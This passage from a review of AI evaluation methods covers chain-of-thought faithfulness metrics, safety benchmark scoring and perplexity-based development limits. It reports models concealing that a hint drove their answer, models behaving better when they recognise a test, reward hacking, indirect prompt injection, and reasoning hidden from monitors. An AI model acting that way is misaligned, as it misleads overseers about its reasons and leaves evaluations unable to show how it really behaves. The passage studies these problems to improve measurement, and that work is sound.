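| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 81.0% | 69.7% |

Switching from the panel method to Sonnet moved Qwen from first to seventh of the 12 models and OLMo from ninth to third. Each model had about 1,000 cases or more, so noise probably doesn't explain these changes. The two full rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness score was 94.8% with the panel method and 74.8% with Sonnet. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported 39%, using different prompts and a different version of the model.

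Young traces the disagreement to two meanings of "acknowledge". Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested B, and then that its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The keyword patterns require only a mention of the hint, so they label the reasoning faithful. Sonnet requires an admission that the hint was a reason for the answer, and labels the same text unfaithful because it presents the hint as incidental.

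The model switched to B after seeing the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. Someone who wants to know why the model chose B should therefore prefer Sonnet's standard. A mention of the hint may be enough for someone who only wants a warning that the prompt contained something suspicious.

The disagreement was most lopsided on sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion.

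| Type of hint | Cases | Faithful only by the panel method | Faithful only by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 650 | 267 | 52 |
| Question metadata | 1,531 | 151 | 297 |
| Grading information | 2,829 | 313 | 230 |

The classifiers were applying different standards, since random mistakes would not produce a split of 883 to 2. Correcting for a judge's error rates cannot resolve this difference, because the correction requires agreement on which cases are truly faithful. On metadata hints, Sonnet was more lenient because it accepted indirect references, such as "expected format", that contained none of the keywords.

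On hints about grading, the two overall rates differed by only 2.9 points, but the classifiers disagreed on 19% of cases. Most of these disagreements cancelled out in the average. Two metrics can therefore give nearly the same score for a group of cases while often disagreeing about which ones are faithful.

Young had no human labels, so the study cannot show which classifier was more accurate by either standard. The figure for keyword patterns is also uncertain, because the paper's overall rate is 74.4% but its rates for the five types of hint imply an average of about 82%. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the panel method and Sonnet.

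The V-shaped trend did not reappear in this kind of test. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study, a linear fit on model size explained only 7% of the variation in Sonnet's scores. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. A comparison of 12 models from many developers could miss a modest trend, and how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint it used may depend more on the model's training than its size. This result does not directly conflict with that of Lanham and colleagues, who measured whether the reasoning changes the answer rather than whether it mentions the hint.

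### A metric that ranks explanations backwards

Detecting an inverted metric requires cases with known answers, or at least human labels. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested several metrics against FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought that human annotators labelled faithful or unfaithful.

One of them, the benchmark's own step-removal metric, descends from Lanham and colleagues' tests. It deletes one step of the reasoning at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. For reasoning with T steps and a final answer a, the score is

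[ |P(a) − P₁(a)| + … + |P(a) − P_T(a)| ] / T,

where P(a) is the probability of the answer given all the steps and Pᵢ(a) is its probability without step i. A high score is supposed to mean faithful reasoning, because the answer depends on the steps.

Suppose a model solves a problem in four written steps and gives its answer a probability of 0.95. If someone deletes a step, the model can infer it from the others, and the probability falls only to 0.90. The faithfulness score is the size of this drop, 0.05. Now suppose the model could not solve the problem and wrote four steps to justify an answer that somebody had suggested. If someone deletes any one of these steps, the model can't reconstruct the argument, and the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.65. The score is 0.30, so the rationalisation scores as more faithful than the real solution.

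The human labels fit this pattern. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for reasoning that annotators considered faithful and 0.405 for reasoning they considered post-hoc. The next table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) of the step-removal metric and of GPT-4o-mini, which read the question and response and rated how unfaithful the reasoning seemed.

| Chains of thought | Number | Step removal (95% confidence interval) | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
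|---|---|---|---|
| All | 633 | 0.349 (0.305 to 0.389) | 0.771 |
| With correct answers | 363 | 0.333 (0.264 to 0.408) | 0.832 |
| With incorrect answers | 270 | 0.470 (0.402 to 0.538) | 0.635 |

These 633 cases came from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the two models with stored step-removal scores. On all 1,303 fully labelled cases, from four models, the judge's AUROC was 0.782. The step-removal metric was clearly inverted on correct answers, where an evaluator would most want to separate real solutions from rationalisations, and close to chance on incorrect answers.

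Accuracy also confounds these results. Annotators labelled the reasoning unfaithful for 45% of incorrect answers and 14% of correct ones. Assuming that every wrong answer has unfaithful reasoning gives an AUROC of 0.696 on the 633 cases, at least as high as every metric except the judge. Part of the judge's success may also come from spotting wrong answers, but it still beat chance on correct and incorrect answers separately.

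The annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and this may have influenced their labels. The link between errors and unfaithfulness also varies between versions of the benchmark. Incorrect answers make up 69% of the unfaithful cases in the release that Angdembay and colleagues used, but about 52% in the counts from the benchmark's original paper. Until July 2026, the documentation also swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers, so anyone who relied on it would have assigned results to the wrong groups.

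The inversion was weaker for one of the two models, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.29, and nearly disappeared on a set of difficult biology questions. All these results depend on a single benchmark, and the judge's results also depend on a single prompt.

Human labels are also imperfect, because annotators cannot observe what happens inside a model. Angdembay and colleagues therefore tested the metric without annotators. They collected cases in which a model got a problem wrong, then switched to the correct answer after a hint named it, but did not mention the hint. They compared these with problems the model solved unaided. The metric again tended to rank the two groups in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama on 181 cases and 0.251 for Qwen on 186.

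This test is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the faithful examples all came from problems the model could solve, where we would expect deleting a step to matter little. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the test mainly supports their explanation of the inversion and is not fully independent evidence for it. The labels are also noisy, since Llama solved 59% of its hinted problems when it tried them again without a hint.

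Step removal is a reasonable measure of how much a model depends on its written reasoning, because a model that can do without a step depends on it less. But this doesn't make it a good detector of rationalisations, since a model can depend heavily on the text of a rationalisation.

### Testing the metrics themselves

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited facts in a model to create cases where the faithful explanation is known. In one version of the model, the capital of France is Berlin, and in another it is London. Both versions should say that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, and guessing gives 0.5.

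They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. No metric was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. The most reliable one, which rewords the reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same, scored above 0.5 (the score for guessing) in all eight combinations of task and model, but significantly so in only five. Other metrics scored above 0.5 with one model and below it with the other.

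| Metric and task | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots, fact-checking | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Cutting the reasoning short, fact-checking | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Comparing which input words influence the reasoning and the answer, analogies | 0.318 | 0.939 |

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that incomplete sentences may confuse some models, so an answer can change because the text looks strange rather than because the model needed the missing reasoning. The analogy results are less certain than the others because the supposedly faithful explanation was more natural to the models than the alternative in fewer than half the pairs. This suggests that many attempts to change the models' beliefs had failed.

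A metric can have very low diagnosticity without being inverted. Metrics that give only a yes or a no often give both explanations the same score, and Zaman and Srivastava count these ties as failures. On fact-checking with Qwen, cutting the reasoning short had a diagnosticity of 0.030 as a yes-or-no test and 0.752 when it measured changes in probability. Reversing the yes-or-no scores would not have produced a good metric, because most of the failures were ties.

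Angdembay and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, which found AUROCs below 0.5 for related metrics on cases where the researchers had controlled whether the reasoning was faithful. The inversion is therefore less likely to come only from the habits of one group of annotators.

Constructed cases can be unrepresentative, however. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to justify a given answer and trained simple classifiers to recognise these justifications from the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked for all seven models, but those for Llama and Qwen showed no significant ability to recognise unfaithful reasoning in the human-labelled cases. Justifications that a model writes on instruction may differ from the rationalisations it produces unprompted, so a classifier that recognises the former is only weak evidence that it can recognise the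 latter.

Jia and colleagues tested whether several faithfulness metrics point in the right direction. The metrics are based on how information flows from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. They gave two models questions with hints and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four language model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. A good metric should therefore rate Qwen as more faithful.

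One metric measured how uncertain a separate model remained about the answer after reading only the reasoning. Others measured how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. All of these ranked Qwen as more faithful, as expected. Another metric, KL-Nec, measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted when the researchers blocked the model's access to its reasoning. The models differed significantly on KL-Nec, but in the wrong direction, because the probabilities shifted less for Qwen, the supposedly more faithful model.

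KL-Nec resembles Lanham and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without reasoning, and it may fail for a similar reason. But the test compared only two models, so a metric with no validity would produce the correct ranking half the time. Testing many cases per model makes the measured difference more precise but doesn't add rankings. The test also used acknowledgement of a hint as its standard, and Young's results show that a different judge might have ranked the models differently.

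A stricter test would edit individual explanations and check whether a detector's verdict changes when it should. *SIFT* (2026) requires a detector to pass two such checks. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that preserves faithfulness, such as a harmless rewording, and should move in the right direction after an edit that makes faithful reasoning unfaithful or the reverse. A metric that reacts strongly to every edit would fail the first check, and one that rates unfaithful reasoning as more faithful would fail the second.

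### Using a metric with a known sign

An inverted metric still contains information. Reversing the step-removal scores raises the AUROC from 0.349 to 0.651, and from 0.333 to 0.667 on correct answers. An evaluator with too many correct answers to review could start with those with the highest step-removal scores, since they are more likely to be rationalisations. The judge would still do better, and on incorrect answers the reversed metric scores only 0.530, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

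The original scores can also measure how much an answer depends on the written steps, but that dependence should not be called faithfulness. The scores should not be the standard for testing other detectors. Angdembay and colleagues found a signal that correlated at 0.87 with the step-removal metric but predicted the human labels no better than chance.

Evaluators can safely reverse a metric only if they have checked its direction on labelled cases from the same model and a similar task. In Zaman and Srivastava's fact-checking test, reversing the metric based on replacing reasoning with dots would raise its diagnosticity from 0.280 to about 0.72 for Gemma but lower it from 0.824 to about 0.18 for Qwen.

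## Single scores as stand-ins for safety

A metric that reverses a safety conclusion does the most damage when it is the only number people see. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) argues that people often choose between safety benchmarks by reputation, metric name and headline score, without reading how the creators calculated that score.

### Metrics that share a name

Solanke catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and recorded each metric's formula, judge and way of combining results. Metrics with the same name often measure different things. A "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information in one benchmark, but it is an equally weighted score for personalised safety in another and a weighted score for medical safety in a third. An attack success rate may count every success, count each successful strategy once, or grade successes by severity.

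Benchmarks calculate overall scores in different ways. Some average their components equally, and others weight them by domain or difficulty. A few rank models lexicographically, comparing them on the most important component and using the next only to break ties. Suppose model A scores 90 for privacy and 60 for fraud prevention, while model B scores 89 and 80. B has the higher equally weighted average, 84.5 to 75, but A ranks higher lexicographically if privacy comes first.

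Solanke did not count how many metrics clash in this way, so the catalogue shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

One benchmark in the catalogue, NESSiE, shows how much the design of a single score can matter. Its tasks come in pairs. In one task the model should withhold some information, and in the other it should provide information that the user is allowed to have. The benchmark reports how often the model gets each kind of task right and how often it gets both right in the same pair. These invented results show how the scores can disagree:

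| | Withholds correctly | Provides correctly | Both correct in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| Model B | 85% | 85% | 72% |

B is better on both separate scores but worse on the joint one, because its failures are spread over more pairs. Someone who only wants to prevent leaks should still choose B. The joint score is more useful if the model has to apply a whole policy correctly, because a model that refuses everything would get 100% for withholding information but 0% on the joint score.

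### From a score to a risk

Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 use the share of passes or failures as their main or only metric. This share is only the observed rate on a chosen set of requests and does not measure how often users send such requests, though some benchmarks call it a probability of unsafe behaviour.

Yu and colleagues recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how common harmful requests are in real use. They found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk this implies. A simple version of the calculation is

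harmful answers per million requests = 1,000,000 × (share of requests that are harmful) × (failure rate).

With invented numbers, the ranking can also reverse.

| | Harmful requests | Failure rate | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | 1 in 5,000 | 10% | 20 |
| General chatbot | 1 in 200 | 2% | 100 |

The chatbot's failure rate on the benchmark is a fifth of the homework helper's, but the chatbot gives an estimated five times as many harmful answers because it receives 25 times as many harmful requests. This estimate assumes that models fail as often on real harmful requests as on the benchmark's, which may be wrong if real attackers try repeatedly or write requests unlike those in the benchmark.

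Yu and colleagues also converted failure rates into money and estimated an annual liability of roughly $10,000 for a medium-sized platform. This is also a single number, but its inputs are explicit, so readers can replace any they disagree with. The severity of each failure is often the weakest input. Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 have a principled justification for those levels.

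The calculation also covers only the failures someone thought to test for. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of the benchmarks as testing known risks with predetermined triggers.

### Safety scores that follow capability

More capable models may score higher on a safety benchmark even if nobody has worked on their safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores followed general ability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

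They first gave each model a capabilities score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each test, they converted a model's result into z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all the models. The capabilities score is

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models' combined scores out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Among 26 chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. If the weights were all equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. The actual scores included −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat and 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

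Ren and colleagues then reversed safety metrics where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They calculated the rank correlation of each metric with the capabilities score and with the amount of computation used to train each model.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

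Both benchmarks measure how much people like a model's answers, or a language model's estimate of this. Researchers often use them as tests of alignment. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability test. This is plausible because people tend to prefer answers from more capable assistants.

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. A low correlation suggests that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, but not that it measures safety well, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to look less safe. We expect one for a test of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, because a model that knows more biology is likely to know more dangerous biology too. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be unrelated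 to capability, and recommend that creators of new benchmarks report the correlation.

A high correlation with capability scores does not prove that a safety benchmark measures only capability. Developers with more money may train larger models and also do more safety work, which would raise both scores.

Correlation with capability can reverse the conclusion that newer models are safer. Here are four hypothetical models:

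| Model | Generation | Capability | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 40 | 60 |
| B | Old | 60 | 70 |
| C | New | 60 | 65 |
| D | New | 80 | 75 |

The new generation's average safety score is 5 points higher, at 70 instead of 65. But the new model C scores 5 points lower than the old model B, which has the same capability. Within each generation, a model that is 20 points more capable scores 10 points higher on safety. The new generation is on average 20 points more capable, so its average safety score would have risen by 10 points if nothing else had changed, but it rose by only 5.

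The right comparison depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether safety research has improved models should hold capability fixed. Someone choosing between the models as they are may prefer the raw scores, because greater capability can itself prevent accidents. Greater capability can also make deliberate misuse more harmful, as Ren and colleagues point out, and a benchmark that tests only for accidents would not measure that risk.

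Anthropic's recent results have a similar problem. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the company's automated misalignment scores for four models in order of increasing size.

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Larger models look better aligned in evaluations, but Anthropic's chief science officer cautioned that models are also increasingly aware of being evaluated, which complicates the result. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. To separate better alignment from better test recognition, evaluators would need to compare models that recognise tests equally often, or observe models in situations they cannot distinguish from real work.

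### Perplexity as a basis for limits

Another approach is to measure capability directly and limit it until safety methods catch up. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 article by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

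Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If p₁ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that always divides its probability equally between four possible tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 4. Lower values mean better predictions. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss when they use it to measure the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text.

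OpenAI tests its models on code from its private codebase. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

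Pachocki argues that perplexity stays informative while other tests become obsolete. For example, the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, but developers can still compare how well older and current models predict general text.

Perplexity is an indirect proxy for safety because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for danger. Yu and colleagues note that perplexity measures how well a model fits particular text sequences, not the risk of a harmful event in use. Pachocki says it was unclear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. Nobody could therefore justify a limit of 0.70 by pointing to a known danger at 0.69. The argument for a limit is that unexpected abilities are likely to appear as perplexity falls, and that developers should be able to monitor models before that happens.

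### Models in opposite orders

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published the same kind of data for Anthropic. He objected that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that uses rewards to teach models to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

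| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is more advanced than o3 by pretraining loss but less advanced by the capability index. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The two measures also disagree, though by less, on Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

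The index is a proxy too, and Anthropic calculates this version itself. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that it differs from Epoch's own index and suggests that it probably includes more programming and agent tasks. But OpenAI agrees that loss can miss gains in capability. Pachocki lists, among perplexity's weaknesses, that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

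Loss and task performance can also diverge before reinforcement learning begins, because loss averages over all tokens and most tokens have little effect on the result. In a hypothetical set of solved problems, for example, 95% of the tokens are routine and 5% are decisive.

| | Probability of correct routine token | Probability of correct decisive token | Log-perplexity | Chance of three correct decisive tokens |
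|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.8% |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 6.4% |

Model A has the better log-perplexity because it predicts routine tokens slightly better. But model B is eight times as likely to solve a problem that requires three decisive tokens in a row.

### Effects of the limit itself

A limit would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that they could do this with almost no drawback by changing how they train a model, without making it weaker. For instance, a developer might leave some code out of pretraining, which would raise the model's loss on a code test, and teach it to program later. This would be an unusual case of Goodhart's law, since developers normally try to make their test results look better.

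Kaplan is also concerned that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit could slow the fall in loss and still make models less safe, just as a drug can improve a surrogate measure while harming patients in another way.

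There is also a safety argument for limiting pretraining in particular. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning internally, without writing it in a chain of thought that a monitor could read. He still expects independent monitoring to help detect specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with evaluations, if developers improve the monitoring as models grow. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether hidden reasoning or flawed rewards are the greater danger, which neither a loss curve nor a capability index can show.

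In addition to loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supports external auditors inside companies and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Pachocki's limits would also use measurements other than loss, so the two proposals differ less than they may seem to. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work on new models and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

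### Comparing loss between companies and over time

Companies' losses are not directly comparable, because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so the sum of −ln p is 900 for both. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but not differences in training data.

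The same issue might affect comparisons within one company. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens introduced with GPT-4o. If the new method produces fewer tokens, an uncorrected graph would understate progress at that point.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the results and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

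This does not mean capability grew seven times as fast. Some text is impossible to predict perfectly, so log-perplexity has an unknown lower bound above zero. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach that bound.

The cause of the acceleration also matters. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. gw (2026) argues similarly in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep section partly reflects catching up and is a poor basis for predicting later progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

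AI progress also appears to accelerate at different times depending on whether it is measured by loss or by capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, driven by reasoning models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between those two models, which came out almost three years apart. A reader of the loss curve alone might conclude that progress had nearly stopped until 2026.

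### The case for one number

A single score is easier to compare, and loss is easy to measure because it needs no judge, whose errors could favour one model. Private text also makes a good test. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes comments in which the team behind that model called OpenAI's internal codebase its best test data, because the code is not public and models cannot have memorised it.

Developers can also predict loss before they train a model, so they could tell whether a planned model was likely to cross a limit. They often discover its other abilities only after building it. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

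Training compute is another single number that developers know in advance, but it becomes less informative as training methods improve. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with far fewer. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by thezvi considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric.

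The strongest argument for choosing one number in advance is that a long list of metrics lets companies pick a flattering one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, tracks 17 safety indicators. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives results for two of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting gaps in an evaluation to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads, with a 2.3% chance of compromise. OpenAI and Google could therefore each truthfully advertise that its model ranked first on a safety metric.

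More indicators also produce more false leads. Suppose that two models are equally safe on all 17, that the results are independent, and that on each indicator noise has a 2.5% chance of giving the first model a statistically significant lead. The chance that it leads significantly on at least one is

1 − 0.975¹⁷ ≈ 35%.

Choosing one metric in advance prevents this, but so does choosing several metrics and a rule for using them. For example, a rule could require models to stay within limits on both loss and capability. With invented limits of 0.89 for loss and 145 for Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4.5 would exceed the limit on loss and o3 the limit on capability, while GPT-4o and o1 would pass. Such a rule avoids having to decide how much loss is worth a point on the index. However, each added metric makes measurement error more likely to block a model that should have passed.

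### Combining indicators

A composite index is meant to cover more of what matters while keeping the simplicity of one number, but someone has to choose the weights. In a hypothetical panel, model X has a reward hacking rate of 1% and a prompt injection rate of 8%, while model Y has rates of 10% and 2%. X looks safer if reward hacking gets more than 40% of the weight; below that, Y does. Equal weights favour X, with an average rate of 4.5% against 6% for Y, but there is no reason to assume that the two failures are equally serious.

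Putting the indicators on a common scale can weight them in ways nobody chose. A common method gives the best model on each indicator a 0 and the worst a 1, and places the others proportionally between them. Each model's average then depends on which other models are in the panel.

| Third model's reward hacking and prompt injection rates | X | Y | Safer of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 9% | 0.43 | 0.08 | Y |
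| 12% and 90% | 0.03 | 0.41 | X |

Neither X's nor Y's behaviour changes between the two rows. A third model with a very high reward hacking rate stretches that scale, so the difference between X and Y on reward hacking shrinks and prompt injection determines their order. A third model with a very high prompt injection rate has the opposite effect. A developer could therefore move up or down such an index because a competitor released an unusually bad model. Fixed reference points, such as 0% and 100%, would prevent this.

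Missing results can also determine the ranking. A composite needs a value for every model on every indicator, and publishers may fill gaps with estimates, such as the result for an earlier version. Suppose that nobody has measured Y's reward hacking rate. With equal weights on the original percentages, Y looks safer than X if the estimate is below 7% and less safe if it is above. If the index printed only the totals, readers couldn't see that the ranking depends on an estimate.

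## Methods for comparing metrics

Evaluators can test whether a ranking depends on the metric, the weights or the way they handle missing data, often without collecting new responses. Most of the methods come from statistics, psychology and economics. Most can show only where and how much metrics conflict; finding out which of two conflicting metrics is wrong requires comparison with human labels or real outcomes.

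### Counting inversions

The simplest test takes the scores that two metrics give to the same systems and counts the pairs of systems that they put in opposite orders. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

inversion rate = (pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

tau = 1 − 2 × inversion rate.

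A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they agree on half the pairs, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

When Sakib and colleagues moved the same hostile text from tool outputs to tool descriptions, 35 of the 78 pairs of models changed order. That gives a Kendall's tau of 1 − 70/78, or about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the inversion rate (the share of pairs that changed order) is 39.7% to 52.6%, which corresponds to a tau between −0.05 and 0.21. The same conversion works for the four task areas and for a comparison with each model's riskier route.

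| Rankings compared | Inverted pairs (of 78) | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and descriptions, all tasks | 35 | 0.10 |
| Banking only | 43 | −0.10 |
| Slack only | 38 | 0.03 |
| Travel only | 30 | 0.23 |
| Office work only | 45 | −0.15 |
| Outputs and the higher of the two rates | 15 | 0.62 |

Part of the agreement in the last row is automatic, because the two numbers are identical for any model that is more vulnerable through tool outputs. The conversion to tau is approximate if any models tied, because Sakib and colleagues count a pair as inverted when the two models tie on one route but not the other.

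An inversion rate gives every pair of models the same weight, so it doesn't show whether the order of a particular pair is likely to reverse. Zhang found a mean tau of 0.89 between the rankings from 12 wordings of a judge's instructions, then checked individual pairs by resampling the test requests 1,000 times. At least two wordings disagreed about the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 83.6% of the resamples. For eight of the 15 pairs, including every pair with DeepSeek V3, wordings disagreed in 1% of the resamples or less.

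Noise also inverts pairs of systems. To see how many inversions it could explain, evaluators can split the requests into two random halves, score both halves with the same metric and count the inversions between the two rankings. If two different metrics produce no more inversions than this, noise may explain all of them. With only two systems, tau must be 1 or −1, so the size of each difference and its confidence interval are more informative.

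### Dominance and severity scales

Many metrics differ only in how many points they give to each level of harm, and evaluators can compare two systems under all of these metrics at once. For each system, they calculate the share of responses at or above each severity level. If one system's share is never higher than the other's and is lower for at least one level, that system dominates, meaning it ranks as safer on every scale that gives more points to worse harms.

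To see why, let w₁ be the points for a moderate harm and w₂ the extra points for a severe one. Let G₁ be the share of responses that are at least moderately harmful and G₂ the share that are severely harmful. Then

average severity = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂.

Both weights are positive, so a system with lower shares at both thresholds always has a lower average. If each system does better at a different threshold, making one of the weights large enough will reverse the ranking.

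Suppose model A gives moderately harmful answers to 10% of requests and no severely harmful ones, while model B gives severely harmful answers to 4% and no moderately harmful ones.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderate | 10% | 4% | B |
| Severe | 0% | 4% | A |

Neither model dominates. If a severe harm counts k times as much as a moderate one, A scores 10 and B scores 4k, so they tie when k is 2.5. B is safer below that value and A is safer above it. Which model readers should prefer therefore depends on how much worse they believe a severe harm is than a moderate one.

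*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) reaches a more pessimistic result about surveys in which people choose one of a few levels of happiness. Each answer covers an interval on an underlying continuous scale, so researchers have to estimate how people are distributed along it. With large samples, the estimated distributions for two groups almost always cross, as any two bell curves with different spreads do. Some rescaling that keeps the levels of happiness in order will therefore reverse which group is happier on average. Bond and Lang found that whether men had become happier relative to women depended on whether they assumed a normal or a log-normal distribution.

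Safety evaluators face the same problem if "moderate" covers a wide range of harms. If one system dominates the other in the shares, scales that give every moderate harm the same number of points will rank the two systems the same way, but one system's moderate harms could still be worse than the other's.

A reversal may be mathematically possible but require a scale that nobody would defend. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, examine how much such rescaling threatens real findings. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close a happiness scale is to having equal steps, because small departures may make no practical difference. This argument is weaker for severity scales, where equal steps are not a natural assumption. For example, an answer that could contribute to a death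 may be thousands of times worse than a rude one.

### Ambiguous outcomes

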